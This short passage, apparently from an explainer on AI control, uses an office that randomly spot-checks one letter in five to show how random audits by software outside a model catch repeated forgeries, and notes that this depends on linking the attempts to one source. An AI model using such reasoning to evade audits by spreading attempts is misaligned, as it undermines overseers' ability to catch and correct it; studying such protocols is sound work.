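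Suppose the office checks one letter in five, chosen at random by software outside the model, and bars anyone caught with a forgery. A man who sends ten forged letters has an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8^10), so repeated tries count against him. This again requires the office to know that the ten letters came from one man. The woman need not worry about the check, though she may wait a few days longer for her money if the office picks her letter.
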